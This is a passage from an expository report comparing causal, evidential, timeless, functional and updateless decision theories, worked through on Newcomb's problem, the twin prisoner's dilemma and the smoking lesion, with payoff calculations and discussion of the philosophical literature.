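The separation also saves work. With two acts and ten possible observations, there are 1,024 policies, but an agent who knows that the conditions hold can make ten separate choices between two acts, or just the one for the observation she has received. The proof doesn't apply to an observation with probability zero, because what a policy prescribes there doesn't affect its expected value, and a TDT agent would have to divide by zero to condition on it.

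Condition 2 is also relevant to a remark by MacDermott and colleagues that it is somewhat difficult to construct a reasonable problem in which an agent who conditions on her observation chooses differently depending on whether she compares acts or policies. The coin game from LessWrong, which pays $10 or $20 only if the agent's choices on heads and tails match, seems to be such a problem. An agent who conditions on heads takes the $20 if she compares policies, but she may take the $10 if she compares only acts.

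### Newcomb's problem with a coloured light

A variant of Newcomb's problem, invented for this report, illustrates the conditions. Before the agent chooses, a light comes on, red or green with equal probability. In the first version, the predictor knows the colour and predicts, with 99% accuracy, what the agent will do on seeing it. The predictor fills the closed box if she predicts one-boxing.

Condition 1 holds because the agent's policy has no influence on the light. Condition 2 holds because, once the light is red, the contents of the box depend only on what the agent does on red, and likewise for green. On either colour, the expected payoffs are

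- one-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000
- two-boxing: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000

If the light is red, a TDT agent compares these two figures directly and takes one box. An agent using the published version of FDT halves both, since red had a probability of one half, and adds the same amount to each for what would have happened on green. One-boxing is still ahead, by $489,500 instead of $979,000. A UDT1.1 agent compares four policies and chooses the best, which is to one-box on both colours.

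In the second version, the predictor always decides whether to fill the box based on what she expects the agent to do on red. If she predicts one-boxing on red, she fills the box even when the light is green. Condition 1 still holds, but condition 2 fails because the agent's payoff on green depends partly on what the agent would have done on red.

| Policy | Predictor goes by the act at the colour shown | Predictor always goes by the act on red |
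|---|---|---|
| One-box on both colours | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| One-box on red, two-box on green | $500,500 | $990,500 |
| Two-box on red, one-box on green | $500,500 | $10,500 |
| Two-box on both colours | $11,000 | $11,000 |

A UDT1.1 agent one-boxes on red and two-boxes on green, which is worth $990,500. The extra $500 over one-boxing on both colours is half of the $1,000 in the open box, which she can collect on green without affecting the prediction.

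The other rules lead to the same choices. On red, a TDT agent again compares $990,000 with $11,000 and takes one box. On green, she takes both, because her output there has no influence on a prediction about red and so she treats the box as equally likely to be full whichever act she chooses. An FDT agent who sees red also counts the benefit that one-boxing on red brings on green. Weighted by green's prior probability of one half, that benefit is worth $490,000, which raises the advantage of one-boxing from $489,500 to $979,500. If she sees green, two-boxing adds $500 to her overall expectation. The rules agree here even though condition 2 fails, so the two conditions, though sufficient for agreement, are not necessary.

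The verdicts stay the same because one-boxing on red makes the agent richer both when the light is red and when it is green. A TDT agent who sees red ignores the effect on green, while an FDT agent includes it, which only strengthens her preference for one-boxing. The rules would disagree here only if the effect on green favoured two-boxing by enough to outweigh the payoff on red.

The second version also shows how much the agreement between the rules depends on assuming a shared dependence map. Let *r* be a UDT1 agent's probability that she one-boxes on red. By her prior, one-boxing on green is worth 10,500 + 979,500*r*, and two-boxing is worth 11,000 + 979,500*r*. If *r* is the same in both sums, two-boxing is better by $500. But UDT1 conditions on the output instead of intervening, and an agent may reasonably suspect that her choices on red and green are correlated. If *r* is higher given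 one-boxing on green than given two-boxing by more than 500 ÷ 979,500, or about 0.05 percentage points, she will one-box on green.

She avoids this if she has already worked out that she one-boxes on red, because *r* is then 1 under either supposition. A UDT1.1 agent doesn't have this problem, since each policy she considers specifies both choices. UDT1 agrees with the other rules only if the agent's mathematical intuition treats the output on green as irrelevant to the output on red, as the map does.

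### Why CDT and EDT remain apart

If only one observation is possible, it drops out of the older theories' formulas too. EDT then maximises E(V | ACT = a) and CDT maximises E(V | do(ACT = a)), while TDT, FDT and UDT maximise E(V | do(F = a)). These three quantities can still differ, because the theories have the agent suppose different things. By Yudkowsky and Soares's condition, they are equal if the act causes all its correlations with other variables, except the one with the decision function that produces it. Newcomb's problem violates that condition whether or not the agent observes anything.

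MacDermott and colleagues define an updateful and an updateless version of each kind of theory, which provides a useful check. Their verdicts for the two problems without observations are as follows.

| How the theory evaluates options | Newcomb's problem, updateful | Newcomb's problem, updateless | Twin dilemma, updateful | Twin dilemma, updateless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | One-box | One-box | Cooperate | Cooperate |
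| Causal | Two-box | One-box | Defect | Defect |
| Functional | One-box | One-box | Cooperate | Cooperate |

The functional versions agree with each other, as the proof requires. The causal versions disagree in Newcomb's problem, even though it has no observation to condition on, because of how MacDermott and colleagues define an updateless theory. Such a theory stops conditioning on the observation, but it also supposes a different decision rule instead of a different act. Only the second change can affect the verdict in Newcomb's problem. The predictor based her forecast on the agent's decision rule, so intervening on the rule changes the forecast, while intervening on the act does not.

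The twin dilemma also separates causal and functional theories. The agent and her twin run copies of the same source code, and each copy compiles into a policy. An updateless causal agent considers what would happen if only her own copy compiled differently. Her twin's policy would stay the same, so she defects. A functional agent with the same observations considers what would happen if every copy compiled differently. Her twin's policy would then change too, so she cooperates.

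TDT, FDT and UDT all evaluate an action by supposing that the decision function outputs it everywhere the function runs. They differ only in how they treat observations, so they recommend the same action when no observation matters. CDT and EDT can still recommend different actions from each other in these cases.

### Agreement as evidence

If several theories recommend the same act, learning that the act is right does not help to choose between them. Suppose a reader has rejected EDT and gives CDT a probability of 0.4, TDT 0.3, FDT 0.2 and UDT 0.1. She then becomes convinced that one-boxing is correct in Newcomb's problem, so she rules out CDT. The probabilities of the others rise to 0.5 for TDT, about 0.33 for FDT and about 0.17 for UDT. Their combined probability has risen from 0.6 to 1, but their odds relative to one another are still 3 to 2 to 1.

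Someone who watches an agent take one box and cooperate with her twin can rule out CDT, but can't tell which of the newer theories she follows. She might even follow simple EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to judge decision theories by how much utility their followers tend to achieve, but that wouldn't distinguish the theories here, because agents who make the same choices in the same circumstances have the same expected winnings.

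Under the proof's assumptions, the three theories apply the same formula to the same map, so they must give the same answer. Their agreement therefore should not count as three independent arguments for one-boxing. A causal theorist who denies that the agent should suppose a different output of her decision function rejects all three theories with that one objection.

An argument for one of the newer theories over another must rest on a problem where they disagree, or on something other than their verdicts, such as how clearly each specifies the dependence map. For example, MIRI objects that TDT conditions on observations. To show that this is a mistake, TDT's critics need a problem in which conditioning changes what a TDT agent does.

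## Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma

In Newcomb's problem, a TDT agent makes the same choice whether or not she conditions on her observation, because she cannot see inside the closed box, which holds the only thing that depends on her decision. TDT, FDT and UDT therefore follow the same rule here and choose the output *a* with the highest E(V | do(F = a)).

### What each choice is worth

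To apply the rule, the agent supposes first that her function returns "one-box" and then that it returns "two-box". The predictor has modelled the function, so in both cases the prediction has a 99% chance of matching the output. The expected payoffs are

- one-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = $990,000
- two-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $11,000

She takes one box. Yudkowsky and Soares publish these figures for FDT. For TDT, Yudkowsky imagines an agent called Gloria, who works out the average payoff people receive for each kind of decision and chooses the kind with the highest. Against a predictor who is right 90% of the time, one-boxing is worth $900,000 to her and two-boxing $101,000, so she takes one box. A timeless agent who fully understands the problem makes the same choice. UDT's rule leads to one-boxing too, as long as the agent's mathematical intuition also gives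 the prediction a 99% chance of matching its choice.

A simple EDT agent arrives at the same two figures by conditioning on her act. Yudkowsky and Soares give her value for one-boxing as $999,000, but this is a misprint, since the probabilities they give her yield $990,000. EDT leaves out any act with a probability of zero, so she compares the two figures only if she is not already certain what she will do. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the tickle defence and ratification can lead her to take both boxes by pushing her prior probability of one-boxing to zero. An FDT agent can suppose that her function returns "one-box" no matter how unlikely she thinks that is.

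A CDT agent assigns the same probability *p* to the closed box being full whichever act she considers. She values one-boxing at 1,000,000*p* dollars and two-boxing at 1,000,000*p* + 1,000 dollars, so she prefers two-boxing by $1,000 whatever *p* is. If she knows that she follows CDT, she can infer that the predictor probably expected her to take both boxes, so she sets *p* at about 0.01. She then values two-boxing at $11,000, as an FDT agent does, but she values one-boxing at $10,000, while the FDT agent values it at $990,000.

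An FDT agent can foresee that she will take one box, which makes her 99% sure that the closed box is full. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this gives her no reason to switch to taking both, because her confidence depends on her function's returning "one-box". Taking both would have an expected value of $991,000 if she could stay 99% sure that the box was full. But when she supposes that her function returns "two-box", she loses her reason for thinking so, and the expected value falls to $11,000. She can reason this way without believing that her choice causes anything in the past.

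### How accurate the predictor must be

Let *r* be the probability that the prediction matches the agent's output. One-boxing is worth 1,000,000*r*, and two-boxing is worth

1,000*r* + 1,001,000(1 − *r*) = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*r*

One-boxing is better when 2,000,000*r* is greater than 1,001,000, which means when *r* is above 0.5005.

| Accuracy | One-boxing | Two-boxing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
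| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 | Two-boxing |
| 50.01% | $500,100 | $500,900 | Two-boxing |
| 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 | Tie |
| 80% | $800,000 | $201,000 | One-boxing |
| 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 | One-boxing |

The threshold is the same for TDT, FDT and UDT, because the sums contain only the payoffs and *r*. Agents following these theories would choose differently only if they disagreed about *r*. A CDT agent has no threshold and takes both boxes even when the predictor never errs.

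The philosopher David Lewis published the same figure decades before any of the three theories existed. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, used the evidential formula and allowed the predictor to be better at foreseeing one act than the other. If T is the amount in the open box and M the amount that may be in the closed one, the agent should leave the open box when the average of the two accuracies exceeds

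(1 + T/M) ÷ 2

With $1,000 and $1,000,000, this is again 0.5005. The average of the two accuracies matters because a predictor can be right about most players without distinguishing one-boxers from two-boxers. Suppose that 99% of players take one box and the predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone. She is right 99% of the time, but her accuracy is 100% for one-boxers and 0% for two-boxers, which averages 50%. The closed box is always full, so the agent should take both boxes.

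Lewis's formula also gives the largest sum an agent should leave in the open box. If the predictor is 99% accurate for both acts, one-boxing is better as long as the open box holds less than $980,000.

A simple EDT agent has the same threshold but measures *r* differently. For her, *r* is the strength of the evidence her act gives about the prediction, whatever the source of that evidence. Under the three newer theories, *r* includes only matching that comes from her decision function.

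Yudkowsky uses a variable for uncertainty about the predictor's method. With such a variable, we can calculate how likely the predictor must be to run the agent's own computation for one-boxing to be better. Suppose the predictor does this with probability *g* and otherwise tosses a coin. One-boxing then gains $1,000,000*g* on average and gives up $1,000, so it is better whenever *g* is above one in a thousand.

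Below the threshold, all five theories recommend taking both boxes, but they disagree about the expected utilities. Yudkowsky argues that CDT calculates these incorrectly even if the predictor's accuracy is only 0.0001 better than chance. At that accuracy, a TDT agent prefers two-boxing by $800 and a CDT agent by $1,000. The gap doesn't affect the choice between two acts here, but it could affect a choice along a continuous scale, such as how to divide money between two investments.

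### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent who plays against her psychological twin. The two sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate, and both know that they reason the same way from the same considerations. The agent's payoffs are as follows.

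| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A CDT agent defects because her act has no influence on her twin's, and defecting pays $1,000 more whatever her twin does. An FDT agent cooperates because she would get $1,000,000 if the reasoning she shares with her twin led them both to cooperate, and $1,000 if it led them both to defect. Yudkowsky (2010) claims that a TDT agent also cooperates under certain circumstances.

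In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein apply UDT to a twin prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. One of their formalisations of UDT uses proofs instead of probabilities. It starts with the best outcome and searches for a proof that some act leads to it. It finds no proof that either act yields 3, because the twin's act always matches the agent's own. It then moves on to 2, finds a proof that cooperating yields it, and returns "cooperate".

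Soares and Fallenstein present this procedure as a definition of good choice. No one could run it, because it needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given search will ever end. The procedure can also give wrong answers. Anything follows from a falsehood, so a proof that an agent will not perform some act yields a proof that if the agent performs it, the best outcome follows. For example, if the procedure examines an agent that always picks the lowest of three prizes, it may name the middle prize as the best choice. Soares and Fallenstein cite work by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen showing that this does not happen when the procedure examines itself, so their verdict on the twin dilemma stands.

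Like the agent in Newcomb's problem, the prisoners observe nothing that bears on their choice. Both receive the same input, x₀, and F(x₀) determines what each does. Each prisoner's room looks the same whether her twin cooperates or defects, so the proof for a single possible observation applies.

The theories could disagree if the prisoners' inputs differed. If a guard tells one prisoner that she is in the east cell and the other that she is in the west cell, for example, the agent's map contains two outputs, F(east) and F(west). If no arrow joins them, a TDT agent in the east cell treats her twin's act as fixed and defects to gain $1,000.

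An agent following published FDT also counts what would have happened had she been in the west cell. If she gave each cell a probability of one half beforehand, cooperating on "east" costs her $500 on average, because she might be the prisoner in the east cell. It also gains her $500,000 on average, because her twin might be the one there, so she cooperates. These verdicts follow from the two formulas, and they would be the same again if the map treated the cell's name as irrelevant to the prisoners' reasoning.

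### Why the two problems are one

Lewis argued that the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner. In his version, each prisoner may take a transparent box that holds $1,000. If she declines it, her partner receives $1,000,000. This produces the payoffs in the table above, with "decline" for "cooperate" and "take" for "defect". Each prisoner's situation then has three features:

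1. She can take $1,000 or leave it.
2. She may also receive $1,000,000, but nothing she does now affects whether she will.
3. She receives the $1,000,000 if and only if her partner leaves the $1,000.

In Newcomb's problem, the first two features are the same, and the third is that the agent receives the $1,000,000 if and only if the predictor foresaw that she would leave the $1,000. Lewis connects this third feature to the prisoner's dilemma in steps. The prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the agent cannot influence it. No one even has to make a prediction, as long as the $1,000,000 depends on some process whose result would justify one. The best such process is a simulation, in which a replica of the agent faces a replica of her predicament. A prisoner's most readily available replica is her partner, who is in the same predicament.

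The calculation also carries over from Newcomb's problem. If the twin's choice matches the agent's with probability *r*, cooperating has an expected payoff of 1,000,000*r* and defecting 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*r*. An agent who follows any of the three theories therefore cooperates when *r* is above 0.5005. The twin's choice needs to match the agent's only slightly more often than chance, as Lewis observed about the evidential calculation.

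The threshold depends heavily on the payoffs. Soares and Fallenstein consider an opponent who does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. With their payoffs, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. The agent therefore cooperates, but the margin is small because the threshold in their game is 75%. Lewis's formula gives the same figure, since cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises her partner's by 2, making T/M one half. Soares and Fallenstein stress that the arithmetic is easy compared with drawing the dependence map, which requires the agent to recognise that her opponent's behaviour combines her own algorithm with a source of randomness. They know of no general method for doing this.

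Some philosophers deny that the two problems are the same. Badici (2023), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, reports the objection that Lewis neglected asymmetries in what the agents know. Such asymmetries could matter if they gave an agent more reason to expect a match with a predictor than with a fellow prisoner. The calculations above avoid this difficulty by assuming the same *r* in both problems, which is enough for the three theories to treat them alike.

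Lewis thought that the equivalence made Newcomb's problem harder to dismiss as a fantasy, because prisoner's dilemmas are common in real life. But people in real prisoner's dilemmas often meet again, so even a CDT agent may cooperate today to encourage cooperation tomorrow. Yudkowsky considers a CDT agent who faces Newcomb's problem five times. She may plan to take one box in the first four rounds so that the predictor fills the box in the fifth. But the predictor can foresee that she will take both boxes in the fifth round, when she has no later rounds to influence, so it leaves the box empty. She then has no reason to take one box in the fourth round, which the predictor can also foresee, and the same argument applies to each earlier round. Repetition helps a CDT agent only if the predictor bases its predictions on her past choices rather than her reasoning.

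### Superrationality

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter defended cooperation in one-shot dilemmas under the name "superrationality". His argument assumes that a symmetrical game has one rational answer and that all the players are rational enough to find it. They will then all choose alike, so each should make the choice that would be best if everyone made it. Yudkowsky claims that TDT formalises this idea.

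TDT changes the argument's premise. Hofstadter's players expect to agree because they are all rational, but this does not explain how a player could know that cooperation is the rational answer before working out what the others will do. A TDT agent needs to know only that she and her twin run the same computation. She draws one node for its unknown output, with an arrow to each player's act, and compares the payoffs. The players need not reason well. Lewis similarly observed of evidential arguments for cooperation that partners can be alike because they are irrational in the same ways.

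The formal version also shows the limits of superrational cooperation. If the agent's opponent is a CDT agent who will defect in any case, cooperating pays her nothing and defecting pays $1,000, so she defects under all three theories. She cooperates with a twin out of self-interest, since the dollars in the example stand for everything she cares about.

Agents can reach the same result by caring about each other. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, describes two clones who receive five years in prison each if both confess and one year each if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten years. Suppose each clone minds the other's sentence as much as her own. If the other stays silent, their sentences total two years if she does too and ten if she confesses. If the other confesses, the total is ten either way. Staying silent is never worse,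 so a CDT agent has good reason to do it.

Schwarz offers this as a better design for an agent in a world like ours, and as a reason evolution need not have favoured anything like FDT. It does not help with the original question of what an agent should do if she cares only about her own payoff. Schwarz's answer to that question is that she should confess.

### The case for taking both boxes

A causal theorist rejects the supposition behind the figures of $990,000 and $11,000, because the contents of the closed box are already settled. Lewis would take the thousand in both problems, however reliable the predictor and however alike the prisoners, because taking it would leave him with a thousand more than declining it.

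The argument needs careful wording, because simple dominance reasoning can go badly wrong. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells give the example of a moviegoer whom an extortionist asks for $10, threatening to smash her windshield if she refuses. She should clearly pay, because paying $10 saves her a $1,000 repair. Yet whether the windshield ends up broken or whole, she is $10 better off if she has not paid. She would be wrong to refuse on that basis, because the comparison holds fixed the condition of the windshield, which her choice controls.

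Causal dominance avoids the mistake by considering only states of the world over which the agent knows she has no causal influence. One option causally dominates another if it has a better result in every such state. The standard argument for two-boxing has two premises:

1. An agent should never choose an option that another option causally dominates.
2. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes causally dominates taking one.

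She should therefore take both boxes. The same argument, with the twin's act in place of the box's contents, supports defection.

Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, and James Joyce reply that one-boxers end up richer because the problem rewards irrationality. A two-boxer never had the chance to win $1,000,000, since her box was empty before she chose. Joyce imagines a two-boxer, Rachel, who envies the options of a one-boxer, Irene, but not her choice. Gibbard and Harper add that if riches proved rationality, even someone who could see the million should leave the thousand behind, which they regard as absurd.

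Spencer and Wells describe the inequality as one of "environmental fortune". One-boxers almost always choose in a room that contains $1,001,000, while two-boxers almost always choose in one that contains $1,000. One-boxers therefore usually leave with more money, even if taking one box is the worse choice in either room.

### Two-boxing without causal dominance

Spencer and Wells defend two-boxing, but they think the first premise of the standard argument is false. In one of their counterexamples, the agent presses a white or a black button, with either hand, and receives the contents of the box of that colour. One box holds $100 and the other nothing. A predictor they call the Semi-Frustrater put the money in the box whose button she expected the agent not to press. The agent earns an extra $5 for using her right hand, but the Semi-Frustrater is 90% accurate about right-handed presses and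 only 50% accurate about left-handed ones.

Pressing a given button with the right hand pays $5 more than pressing it with the left, wherever the money is, so the right-handed options causally dominate. But a right-handed press is worth 0.1 × 100 + 5 = $15 on average, and a left-handed press is worth 0.5 × 100 = $50. Spencer and Wells conclude that the agent should use her left hand. The three newer theories also recommend the left hand, provided that the Semi-Frustrater's forecasts track the agent's decision function.

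Spencer and Wells see two differences between this game and Newcomb's problem. First, everyone in the button game chooses in a room that contains $105, so left-handers end up richer because of their choices, not their surroundings. Second, the agent in the button game can't know both what she will do and that it is best, because once she is confident that she will press white with her right hand, she expects the money to be in the black box. In Newcomb's problem, she can be certain that she will take both boxes and still know that taking both pays $1,000 more than taking one.

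They build their own argument on this second difference. An option's *actual value* is the value of the outcome that would in fact result if the agent chose it. If she can know that an option has the highest actual value, and could still know this on the supposition that she chooses it, she is rationally required to choose it. Taking both boxes meets this condition in Newcomb's problem, but no option in the button game does.

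This argument is stronger than the one it replaces because it doesn't rely on a principle with known counterexamples. But it still depends on the assumption that if a two-boxer had taken one box, its contents would have been the same. An FDT agent denies that this is the relevant comparison. Spencer and Wells recognise that a one-boxer has to reject actual value, calculated this way, as the standard for what an agent objectively ought to do. They consider a replacement suggested by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, which uses only facts that the agent's act gives no evidence about, and find its consequences highly unintuitive.

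### Rival notions of dominance

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that dominance cannot settle the dispute, because every way of supposing a different choice has its own notion of dominance. Two-boxing dominates if the agent holds fixed everything that her physical act does not cause. An FDT agent instead holds fixed whatever does not depend on the output of her decision function. The contents of the box depend on that output, but the predictor's accuracy on this occasion does not, so the columns of her decision table are "predictor accurate" and "predictor inaccurate" instead of the usual "box full" and "box empty".

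| | Predictor is right this time | Predictor is wrong this time |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

If the predictor never errs, only the first column is possible and one-boxing dominates. If the predictor is 99% accurate, neither option dominates, and the agent has to weigh the columns by their probabilities. The expected payoffs are then $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, as before. Yudkowsky and Soares say that switching from one box to two makes the agent worse off when she holds the dependence fixed, which is true on average but not in every case.

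An FDT agent could also use the table to answer Spencer and Wells. She could define the objectively best option as the one with the best outcome given all the facts that do not depend on her function's output. That option is one-boxing if the predictor is right this time and two-boxing if the predictor is wrong. The agent doesn't know which is true, so she can't choose by this standard and must use expected utility instead. But the definition implies that, if the predictor was right, a friend who could see a full box and urged her to take both would be giving her objectively bad advice, and Spencer and Wells would regard that as a refutation.

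Causal and functional theorists can each accuse the other of making the moviegoer's mistake. Causal theorists think that whether the prediction is right depends on the agent's act. Once the box is full, taking one box makes the prediction correct and taking both makes it false, so the columns in the FDT agent's table depend on her choice. Functional theorists think the contents of the box depend on the agent's choice, because they depend on the function that produces that choice. Both sides agree that an agent should hold fixed only what doesn't depend on her choice, but they disagree about what that is.

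Yudkowsky and Soares claim that CDT requires agents to imagine something impossible. They compare imagining a different act while the decision function stays the same to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048. Schwarz rejects this description in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He says that a causal theorist who imagines taking one box can also imagine that her decision function returns "one-box". Only the prediction stays fixed, so the predictor is wrong in that scenario.

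A predictor who errs 1% of the time could make such a mistake, so the objection that the imagined scenario is impossible fails in the standard version of Newcomb's problem. The objection is stronger when the predictor is infallible or the twin is an exact copy. Even then, a causal theorist can reply that she is asking what the act would cause, not whether the scenario could occur. Yudkowsky and Soares show that dominance is not a neutral test, but they do not show that the causal version is the wrong one.

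### Which problems are fair

Yudkowsky and Soares have a second reply, besides their comparison with alphabetical decision theory, to the charge that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. A critic can reasonably say that a problem rewards a bad theory if there is independent evidence that the theory is bad. Causal theorists have such evidence against EDT, they argue, because its followers give up smoking for no benefit in the smoking lesion problem. FDT agents smoke, so this evidence does not count against FDT. A critic who calls FDT irrational merely because its followers take one box is assuming what she set out to prove.

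Like the first reply, this one answers the charge of irrationality but leaves the dominance argument untouched.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue for FDT on the grounds that its followers end up richer. They concede that no theory does best in every problem, since a mind reader could always pay people for following a rival. They therefore restrict the comparison to *fair* problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. They count Newcomb's problem as fair, and they report finding no intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival.

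Yudkowsky had drawn a similar boundary in 2010. In an *action-determined* problem, the outcome depends only on what the agent physically does, and no agent can do better than one who follows CDT. In a *decision-determined* problem, the outcome may also depend on the kind of decision the agent makes, which a predictor can learn before the agent acts. Gloria does at least as well as any other agent in decision-determined problems, and therefore also in action-determined problems, which are a special case of them.

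A causal agent with enough warning has a reason to become like Gloria. If she made a binding commitment to take one box before the predictor examined her, the commitment would cause the predictor to fill the box. By the figures above, she should be willing to pay up to $979,000 to make that commitment. If she hasn't committed by the time the predictor has gone, she sees no point in one-boxing. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as a sign that CDT is not the right theory, since it advises its own followers to stop using it. They acknowledge that some causal theorists, including Joyce, see nothing irrational in this inconsistency. Those theorists hold that making the commitment and taking one box without it are different acts with different effects.

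Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the definition of fairness assumes what it should establish, because which problems count as fair varies with how "depends" is read. A causal theorist will say that the outcome of Newcomb's problem depends on the contents of the closed box, which the agent can't control, so the problem is unfair. An evidential theorist will read "depends" as evidential dependence, and by that standard EDT will often do better than FDT. FDT comes out ahead only if "depends" is read in a sense close to FDT's own notion of dependence.

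In a comment under the same essay, Schwarz proposes instead comparing theories across many decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them. If the box is full, a causal agent, who two-boxes, gets $1,001,000 and a one-boxer gets $1,000,000. If it is empty, they get $1,000 and nothing. The causal agent gets $1,000 more in both cases. Schwarz admits that he cannot prove that his test is better, and Yudkowsky and Soares have no neutral proof that theirs is.

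Yudkowsky and Soares point out a problem with their definition. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who makes the same choice as the copy. The punishment depends only on what a player does, so the game looks fair, but the FDT agent always matches her copy and loses, while a CDT agent may well escape. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that a proper comparison would have the CDT agent play against a copy of herself, but they know of no general way to convert a problem that is unfair to one theory into the corresponding problem for another. A TDT or UDT agent would also lose to her own copy, whether or not she updated on what she saw, because the same function produces her choice and the copy's.

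## The smoking lesion

In Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma, a simple EDT agent makes the same choice as agents who follow TDT, FDT or UDT, and only the CDT agent chooses differently. In the smoking lesion problem, which the philosopher Brian Skyrms published in 1980, the simple EDT agent is the only one who chooses differently.

Yudkowsky and Soares set the problem in an imaginary world where smoking does not cause lung cancer. Some people have an arterial lesion that makes them love smoking and gives them a 99% chance of fatal lung cancer. People without the lesion have a 1% chance. The agent cannot observe whether she has the lesion and cannot remove it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her even if she dies soon, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

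| | No cancer | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Smoke | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

### Newcomb's problem with the names changed

These payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Gibbard and Harper with noticing that the rest of the model is also the same once its variables are renamed.

| Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|
| Agent is disposed to take one box, or both | Agent lacks the lesion, or has it |
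| Predictor expects one-boxing, or two-boxing | No cancer, or cancer |
| Closed box is full, or empty | Agent survives, or dies |
| Agent takes one box, or both | Agent refrains, or smokes |

A simple EDT agent conditions on her act, so she gets the same figures as before, $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking, and she refrains. These figures assume that every smoker has the lesion and no one else does, just as the model of Newcomb's problem assumes that an agent's act reveals her disposition.

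A much weaker correlation would have the same effect. Let *s* be the proportion of smokers who have the lesion and *t* the proportion of non-smokers who have it. The lesion lowers the chance of survival by 98 percentage points, so refraining is better for a simple EDT agent by

980,000(*s* − *t*) − 1,000

If 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have the lesion, she values refraining at $794,000 and smoking at $207,000. She smokes only when the gap between *s* and *t* is about a tenth of a percentage point or less.

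A CDT agent can also reuse her model of Newcomb's problem. Her act has no effect on the lesion or the cancer, so her chance of survival is the same whether or not she smokes. Smoking adds $1,000, so she smokes.

Most philosophers think that she is right, and causal theorists such as James Joyce have used this to argue for two-boxing. They say that refraining is clearly irrational and that one-boxing is irrational by analogy, because leaving $1,000 behind cannot fill the box, just as not smoking cannot remove a lesion. Nozick also favoured two-boxing, but he warned against relying too heavily on this kind of argument. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes, he says that someone who uses a clear case to settle an unclear one may have to explain why only one of them is clear if they are alike in every way that matters.

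### The precommitment test

Yudkowsky looks for the difference between Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion by asking what a CDT agent would do if she could bind herself in advance. He imagines that people surrounded by temptations have evolved the ability to make resolutions they cannot reconsider. Before the predictor examined her, a CDT agent would resolve to take one box. She would have no reason to resolve to avoid smoking, because she would lose $1,000 worth of enjoyment without changing her chance of cancer.

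The timing of the resolution matters only in Newcomb's problem, where it has to come before the prediction. In the smoking lesion problem, what people resolve to do has no effect on whether the lesion forms, even if they make the resolution in childhood, before the lesion has formed.

The test is an answer, on CDT's own terms, to Gibbard and Harper's claim that the two problems have the same structure. It does not settle what an agent who has made no resolution should do once the predictor has left. To get from the test to one-boxing, a functional decision theorist has to add that the predictor's forecast depends on what the agent's decision function returns, and that this explains both why the resolution works and why the later choice matters.

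### A lesion that selects the agent's desires

The lesion does not depend on the output of the agent's decision function. An FDT agent's dependence map has an arrow from that output to her act, but none from it to the lesion or the cancer. The probability of cancer is therefore the same whether she imagines smoking or refraining, so she prefers to smoke.

This short argument leaves out how the lesion makes people more likely to smoke. An agent's act comes from her decision function, so the lesion must affect which function she runs. Yudkowsky and Soares model this by giving the agent one of two utility functions. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her if she has the lesion and −$1 if she doesn't. She calculates with whichever utility function she has, but she cannot tell which it is.

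She may therefore be running either of two decision functions, F_S with the lesion or F_R without it. Let *p* be her probability that she has the lesion, and let *q* be her probability that F_R returns "smoke". An agent who is in fact running F_S compares these two sums:

- smoking: *p*(10,000 + 1,000) + (1 − *p*)(990,000 + 1,000*q*)
- refraining: *p*(10,000) + (1 − *p*)(990,000 + 1,000*q*)

The $10,000 is $1,000,000 multiplied by the 1% chance of surviving with the lesion, and the $990,000 is $1,000,000 multiplied by the 99% chance of surviving without it. Changing the output of F_S does not change *p*, and it changes what the agent does only if she has the lesion, because otherwise F_R controls her act. Smoking is therefore better by *p* × $1,000.

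Suppose that *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0. Smoking is then worth 0.5 × 11,000 + 0.5 × 990,000 = $500,500, and refraining is worth 0.5 × 10,000 + 0.5 × 990,000 = $500,000. The agent smokes, for an expected gain of $500. Raising *q* to 1 would add $500 to both sums and leave the gain unchanged.

An agent running F_R does a similar calculation with her own utilities, finds that returning "smoke" would cost her (1 − *p*) × $1, and refrains. Among FDT agents, then, everyone with the lesion smokes and no one else does. An FDT agent who notices herself lighting a cigarette can conclude that she has the lesion, which is bad news. But this gives her no reason to put the cigarette out, because a different output from F_S would have left her with the same lesion and less enjoyment.

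### Chewing gum and throat abscesses

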